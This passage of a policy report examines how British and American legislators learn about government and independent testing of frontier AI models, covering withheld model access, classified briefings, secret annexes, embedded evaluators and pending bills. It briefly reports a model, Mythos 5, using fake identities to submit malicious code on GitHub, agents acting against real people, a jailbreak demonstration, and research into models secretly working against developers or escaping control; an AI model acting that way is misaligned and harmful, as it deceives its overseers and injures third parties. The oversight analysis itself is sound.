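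*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the loss of access at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days.

| Launch in 2026 | Model | Did the institute have it before release? | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Mythos 5.1 | No | Financial Times, about a week later |
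| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Cabinet Office statement to the press |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Unclear | Politico reported the White House request on September 24 |
| Mid-November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes, from November 10 to 13 | The institute's report of December 1 |

OpenAI clearly resumed sharing. Constantin reported that a month after the reversal, the institute had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. Little else about the terms is public. OpenAI may have had the right to review the institute's draft, and US agencies may have tested the model first. The December report also covered GPT-6 Astra, but the institute had received that model before the White House request became public, so only GPT-6.2 Astra is evidence of restored access.

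There is much less evidence about Anthropic. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), published on October 23, is the institute's follow-up on the July incident. But Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and the testers may have done the work before September. Since the reversal, the institute does not appear to have published a test of Mythos 5.1, or of any Anthropic model that was unreleased at the time. The White House has reportedly let Anthropic share its models again, but it is unclear whether Anthropic has done so.

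### How Parliament found out

Each time, newspapers were the first to report that a developer had withheld a model. A careful reader of Anthropic's launch post might have guessed on September 1 that the UK institute had no access. Narayan's written statement to Parliament six days later named no models. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged the lack of access by September 25, according to Stan, but the Financial Times had published its story more than two weeks earlier.

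De Zoete and both companies gave evidence to Liam Byrne's committee on October 13. Members could question everyone involved except the White House, but not until two days after the Telegraph reported that the problem was over.

Since the US center stopped publishing, the UK institute's reports have been the main official test results on American models that members of Congress can read. By keeping new models from the institute, the White House could have delayed or prevented those reports as well. A decision about British access therefore also affects what American legislators know, though there is no sign that officials intended this.

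### Does secrecy buy access?

The argument that confidentiality is the price of access has four steps:

1. The institute can't force a developer to hand over an unreleased model.
2. Developers value confidentiality enough for it to affect whether they take part.
3. If the institute disclosed more, developers would therefore submit fewer models.
4. Losing those tests would do more harm than the extra disclosure would do good.

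**Access is voluntary** under British law, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would take legislation. But the argument for confidentiality on these grounds treats access as a bargain between the institute and a developer, and in September the White House seems to have made the decision. It wanted American testers to go first, a demand the institute could not have met by keeping more secrets. A minister reportedly resolved the matter by lobbying Washington.

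Developers clearly value confidentiality for some things, such as launch dates and the design of their filters. In December, Anthropic refused to show Byrne's committee the redacted parts of a report on its research. But companies can be surprisingly open about bad results. After the institute's October follow-up, Anthropic publicly called Mythos 5's behavior in the July test severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). The model had used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

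**More disclosure would mean less testing.** The timing of the first episode seems to support this. The AI Security Institute detected the incident on July 28 and disclosed it on August 4, according to its *Incident Report*. Four weeks later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing. A company that wanted to punish the institute might have done the same.

The White House request is a better explanation. It also applied to OpenAI, and the restriction ended because Washington changed its position, not because the institute became more discreet. Twelve days after the reported reversal, the institute published further findings on Mythos 5. OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra in November even though the institute had published an unflattering result about GPT-6 Astra in September.

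That is only weak evidence that the institute could safely disclose more. Those findings concerned models that were already on the market, and the companies may have agreed in advance to their publication. They might react very differently if the institute published a score before launch or named the company whose safeguards failed in 10 minutes. The institute lost access despite confidentiality, which shows that confidentiality isn't enough to secure access, though it might still be necessary.

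Developers also have reasons to want the tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. A company benefits from fixing these vulnerabilities whether or not the institute publishes a summary, and the institute's former director gave this benefit as the reason companies cooperate. A government result can also make a company's claims more credible, as the December report did for OpenAI's "Critical" rating.

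But a developer can get much of this elsewhere. According to ITPro, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given similar US organizations access to Mythos 5.1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also think the institute faces growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. If Britain alone demanded more publicity, a company could skip the British test and lose fairly little. This is a good reason to take the argument seriously, even though the September episodes don't support it.

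Losing tests could do more harm than publishing more results does good, because a confidential test can still protect the public if the developer fixes what the testers find. Whether it does depends on how many developers would leave, and which ones. Suppose the institute tests ten models a year before release and publishes results on three. It then starts publishing a summary of every test a month after launch, and the developers of two models drop out. Legislators now see results on eight models instead of three, but nobody at the institute looks for flaws in the other two. That might be a good trade if those two are minor products, but probably a bad one if they are the most capable models of the year or if their developers left because they expected poor results.

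Nobody has published the evidence needed to put real numbers into this example. The September episodes undermine the claim that existing secrecy guarantees access, but we can learn little from them about how developers would respond to more disclosure.

### Untested, or tested in secret

Legislators who have only the public record cannot tell, for example, whether the institute tested Claude Opus 5.5 before launch and published nothing, or never received the model.

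The difference affects how worried a legislator should be. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models have a serious weakness, and that the institute finds and publicly warns about 16 of those 20 if it tests all 100 models. That leaves 84 models without a warning, of which 4, or about 5%, are weak. If the institute tests none of the models, 20% are weak. If it tests a random half, it issues 8 warnings on average, which leaves 92 models, of which 12, or about 13%, are weak. A legislator who doesn't know which models were tested has to assume a 13% risk for every model without a warning, although the risk is about 5% for the tested ones and 20% for the untested ones.

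In practice the institute doesn't publish everything it finds, so its silence is even less reassuring than in this example.

As with Grok, the right remedy depends on what caused the gap. A law making access compulsory might work if a company refused for its own reasons, but if the White House told it to refuse, the company would face conflicting demands from two governments. A duty to submit models before releasing them in Britain might also not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to US organizations.

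In October Narayan was preparing amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. According to Butcher, they would tighten the rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. The reported amendments did not cover access to models. A member who wanted to add a clause on access would have needed to show how often developers withheld models and on whose instructions. For evidence, the member would have had to rely mostly on newspaper reports of the two September episodes.

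## Ways to inform legislators without publishing everything

Legislators can get evidence about model testing without relying on newspaper reports or full publication. Companies or officials can brief members privately, and a committee with secure facilities can read classified reports. An agency can publish a summary and put the rest in a secret annex. Outside evaluators can read a company's confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. Most of these arrangements are currently voluntary, though a law could require them.

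### Private briefings

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee separate classified briefings on the companies' new cyber-capable models and what these meant for critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff.

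Anthropic was withholding its Mythos Preview model from the public at the time, so the staff could ask about a model that few people outside the company could examine. Outsiders learned the topics from a committee aide but did not learn any results.

The evidence came from the companies, not from government testers. A company knows its own model best, but it has a product to sell and an interest in what Congress does next, and it chooses which tests to describe. The staff could partly check what they heard about Mythos Preview because the UK institute published its own results that month. They couldn't do the same for a model that only the US center had tested, now that the center has stopped publishing. A committee could fairly easily address this by inviting the government's testers to the same meeting and asking whether their results agree with the company's.

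Briefings have other weaknesses. Staff who attend a classified one can't repeat what they heard to colleagues who lack clearance, and members of other committees may never learn that it happened. If nobody hands over a document, the committee has only its own notes of what a company said. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the committee, told Axios that these meetings help make sure Congress is asking "the right questions". That may be the best use for them, since staff who have heard about a problem in private know which records to request and which witnesses to call.

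Members of the same committee also attended a briefing on jailbroken models, where they saw how someone could use the tools to carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary", and members said it made regulation more urgent. A demonstration like this can persuade people in a way a table of scores can't. But it shows only that an attack can work, not how often it works or how much it adds to what an attacker could find elsewhere. The presenter can also choose the most frightening example.

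### Committees that can read intelligence

Each chamber of Congress has an intelligence committee with secure rooms and cleared staff. The National Security Act requires the president to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. In principle, agencies have to come forward before anyone asks, which gives these committees a big advantage over others.

It is less clear whether the duty covers AI test results. The NSA is an intelligence agency, so the committees can ask about its part in the classified testing process that Trump ordered in June and about its check of the Fable 5 jailbreak. But testing an American company's product involves no spying, so the NSA could argue that it doesn't have to report the results unless asked. The US center isn't an intelligence agency, and it answers mainly to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee,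 which can receive classified material but handle much less of it.

The other two agencies in the classified process, CISA and the Treasury, are overseen by still other committees. Each committee could therefore get one agency's part of the evidence without anyone in Congress seeing all of it. Congress could avoid this by specifying in law which committees must receive the complete results.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses, whom the prime minister nominates and Parliament appoints. The committee oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that includes the NCSC. It can also examine other government units listed in a memorandum with the prime minister. The AI Security Institute's move to the Cabinet Office didn't automatically put it on that list, and the committee has complained for years that ministers leave newer security units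 off it. Unless the memorandum changes, the committee can ask the NCSC what it received from the institute, but has a much weaker claim to the institute's own reports.

Ministers can refuse to give the committee particularly sensitive information. The prime minister can also make it cut passages from its reports if publishing them would harm the agencies' work. However, the committee must disclose that it has cut something, and it marks the gaps with asterisks, which show readers roughly where evidence is missing.

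A more basic limitation of cleared committees in both countries is that their members can't tell other legislators about the secret findings they read. Suppose nine members read that a new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and Parliament then debates a testing law. The nine can vote based on that finding, but they can't give it as their reason. Other members have to decide whether to trust them, and those in an opposing party may not.

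Much of the evidence on AI models is commercially sensitive rather than classified, so legislators could read it under lighter rules. In November 2017, the Commons voted to make ministers hand over their analyses of how Brexit would affect dozens of industries. Ministers gave the material to the Brexit committee and let other members of both Houses read it in a supervised room. The committee published most of it within weeks. A similar arrangement would suit the evidence that Liam Byrne's committee wants from Anthropic. But ministers removed market-sensitive details before handing over the Brexit papers, so legislators given access to a reading room may still not see the most useful evidence.

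### A public summary with a secret annex

Congress often requires agencies to submit unclassified reports but lets them add a classified annex. Mark Warner and four other senators requested this format in August when they asked how officials restrict AI models.

In the earlier example of Fennel 3, an invented model, the testers examined it in March and Fennel launched it on May 1. The testers could write one full report, which an official would split into an annex and a summary. Named committees would get the annex on April 1, when Congress could still ask questions before the launch, and the summary would be published on May 1.

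| Piece of evidence | Public summary, May 1 | Secret annex, April 1 |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Yes | Yes |
| Which model | Fennel 3 | The exact version, and how it differs from the one Fennel plans to release |
| Method | Tasks in planning laboratory work, and an attack on the filter | What the 40 tasks covered and what kind of trick beat the filter |
| Result | 31 of 40 tasks solved; filter beaten in under a day | Results by type of task; filter beaten in 5 hours |
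| Threshold for concern | 25 tasks | Why the testers chose 25 |
| Developer's response | A second filter, which took 30 hours to beat | What the second filter still misses |
| Date | March 2 to 20 | The day Fennel learned of each weakness |

Even the annex leaves out the working trick, because legislators don't need it to judge the risk and every extra copy makes a leak more likely.

A legislator learns from the summary that Fennel 3 scored well above the threshold and that Fennel improved its defenses. The annex could show that the danger is smaller or larger than this suggests. It is smaller if the 9 tasks the model failed were the ones that stop most amateurs, and larger if the model solved all of those and failed only on routine paperwork.

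This can fail if officials put nearly everything in the annex. A summary can also mislead even when it is accurate. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and that the company added that the factor might plausibly have exceeded 2 overall. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

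Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for AI-driven research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Someone with only the public version would have had trouble working that out.

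Someone independent should compare the summary with the annex. METR (2026) did something similar for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the company's stated reasons for them. An agency's inspector general or a committee's cleared staff could do this for a government report.

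An agency could also list each item it withholds, the reason, and the date when that reason should expire. For example, Fennel's filter design might stay secret until the company replaced the filter. British surveillance law already requires a weak version of this. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner reports every year to the prime minister, who can remove sensitive passages before presenting the report to Parliament but must say whether anything was removed.

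### What private evaluators can publish

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI brought outside evaluators into their offices. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It therefore let evaluators see that information and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Legislators can read these reports as soon as they appear.

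The six METR staff embedded at Anthropic have company laptops and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), on a Ukrainian technology site, quotes the publication terms, under which Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture.

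OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors a month later. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication, though the exact terms differ between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms for a six-week review of how OpenAI tests its models for behavior such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which is studying whether models secretly work against their developers.

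| Evaluator and work | What the developer can remove | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, review under the older terms | Any part, or the whole report | METR reported that Anthropic removed nothing |
| METR at Anthropic, terms announced in October | Narrow, agreed categories | Whether it thinks each redaction is justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
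| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The older terms come from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers made minor changes to wording and method after Anthropic commented, but didn't change their conclusions. A veto right can therefore be fairly harmless in a particular case, although readers know this only because METR disclosed it.

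The weaker right to redact mattered much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, rather than only the narrow categories it announced in October. This may be because the work began in August, before that announcement.

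METR still published its main conclusion. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In the main analysis of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Brinsa. The redacted evidence apparently helped METR decide where in that range the true figure lies, which would matter a lot to legislators who want to know whether AI is starting to build its own successors.

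METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table resembles a Vaughn index, except that METR wrote it as the report's author and could say how much each gap mattered. The table gives a committee a precise list of what to request. Byrne's committee asked for the redacted evidence within about a month.

OpenAI's assessors have narrower access. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce wrote that its access wasn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such evaluations and that it expected to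 deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Legislators could miss a lot because of the rule on internal-only models, since companies use their strongest models internally before anyone else can. Transluce will examine at least one of these models and give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee could act on a serious problem, but Congress would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

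Apollo Research's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, have a similar gap for conversations with OpenAI employees. Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. A legislator could ask OpenAI about the refusal, but would have to guess what the employee had described.

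*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a more general problem with relying on outside evaluators. A financial auditor can read confidential accounts and publish a short opinion because accountants largely agree on how to check them. But researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an evaluator could confirm or reject. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't find mistakes in the evaluator's reasoning or develop better standards.

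This is a good argument against accepting an evaluator's verdict in place of evidence. It applies even more strongly to committees, whose members have less expertise than METR. The argument is weaker for a well-defined hacking test, where a model either takes over the network or doesn't, so legislators lose less by relying on a trusted evaluator's summary.

### Whether government testers have stronger rights

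On paper, METR has stronger publication rights at Anthropic than either government has disclosed for its own testers. METR can publish despite the company's objections and criticize the redactions. The published British memoranda and the American announcements contain no such rights. The binding agreements might, but a legislator who reads a report with little detail from the institute can't tell whether the developer cut anything.

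In practice, the UK institute has disclosed more than the public documents suggest. It published its findings on Mythos 5 and on OpenAI's hacking results, and named the models. METR was no freer to publish in its largest assessment so far. The main difference is that METR told readers how much was missing.

Government testers also have superiors who can stop a report, as the White House did with the US center, so the center's rights against developers hardly matter at the moment. METR, a private evaluator, doesn't answer to a minister or a commerce secretary. But a company can end a private evaluator's access, and an evaluator without clearance can't compare a model's abilities with secret intelligence. Private evaluators can therefore be a useful second source for Congress, particularly while the center is silent, but they can't replace all of its work.

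Legislators can question the private evaluators too. Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has testified in the US Senate. A nondisclosure agreement generally doesn't excuse a witness from a congressional subpoena, so a committee could try to compel an evaluator to hand over redacted evidence. If committees did this often, companies would probably regret giving evaluators access. Demanding the evidence from the company, which already has it, would be safer.

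### What the American bills would require

Most of the bills in Congress would give the executive branch more information. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte announced on July 23 with sponsors from both parties (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require model cards (documents describing a model and its tests), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with obligations that depend on the developer's size.

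All of those duties fall on developers. Legislators would learn something from public model cards, but the developer writes those. The audits and incident reports could reveal much more, but they help Congress only if someone publishes them or passes them on. According to Policy Gradients, the bill as introduced would also let a cabinet secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, and would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The override would limit disclosure, since a state could otherwise require reports that Congress had not.

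The sponsors have since revised the bill. By December 4 it would no longer override stronger state laws, Transformer reported, and it set no binding federal safety standards. Transformer compared it with two newer proposals, which would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department:

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model. Officials would need test evidence to decide, so they would see a great deal of it.
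- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They might then learn about internal models that a pre-release test would miss. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Approving models or embedding officials would not by itself inform Congress. A refusal to approve a model might become public, as the June restriction on Anthropic did, but Congress would again know the decision without the evidence behind it.

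A simpler Senate bill from Warner would have given a new safety board access to models at least 45 days before release. Companies would have had to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass it without a vote, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Roll Call reported that Cruz thought the board and the department would have too much authority, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". A board in the same department as the US center would face some of the same political pressure, so a more independent body might also be better for disclosure.

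Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in 2025 that would explicitly require the energy secretary to run a testing program and send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight based on the results. In September they pressed for a vote on it, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Congress would receive recommendations and some evidence, but the secretary would have a lot of control over how much evidence to include.

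In June the House science committee unanimously approved the bill to give the US center a statutory basis. The bill deals mostly with the center's survival. Its sponsor, Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million a year than the $20 million in the bill, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. More money would pay for more tests. According to DLA Piper (2026), a related provision in an earlier draft of Obernolte's wider AI legislation would have the commerce secretary appoint the center's director, so the director would still depend on a member of the president's cabinet.

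Congress could fix most of this with a short reporting clause in any of these bills. The clause might require testers to notify named committees within 30 days of finishing a test, send them the results, with a classified annex if necessary, and list what was withheld. It would also need to require testers to tell the committees when a developer refuses to submit a model. Finally, it should state that confidentiality terms don't bar disclosure to the committees, since an agency might otherwise claim that its agreement with a company prevents it from sharing results.

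Even a good reporting clause can fail, because agencies often miss deadlines for reports to Congress and the penalty is usually no more than an angry hearing. Sending the report to the senior member of each party on a committee would help, since a chair from the president's party might prefer not to complain about a late report.

### What a British testing law could add

Narayan defended voluntary testing in evidence to Parliament on July 8 but said legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that the government still had not committed to a compulsory system. The government's earlier promise to put the institute on a statutory footing would not necessarily create one, because a law can establish a body without giving it the power to demand a model.

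A testing law would have to specify what developers must submit. As eWEEK pointed out, the law might cover only the underlying model or also the agent built on it, with its tools, passwords and internet access. The choice would affect what Parliament could learn. In the institute's July incident, agents with internet access acted against real people, and a test of the model alone might have shown no sign of this behavior.

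Compulsory access would weaken the argument that the institute has to keep its findings confidential so that developers will cooperate. A company subject to the law couldn't respond to an embarrassing report by withholding its next model from testing, unless it kept that model out of Britain. Ministers would then have to justify each refusal to inform Parliament on security grounds or by showing a specific commercial harm.

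Even if testing were compulsory, a minister could still decline to give a "running commentary". Parliament would have to create a separate duty to report, which it could do without making testing compulsory. That duty could require the institute to send Parliament a yearly list of the models it tested before release, with the dates and the reason for any missing results. The institute could send the sensitive findings to the Intelligence and Security Committee if ministers added the institute to that committee's remit. Most of this reporting would need no new access to models, because it concerns tests the institute already runs.
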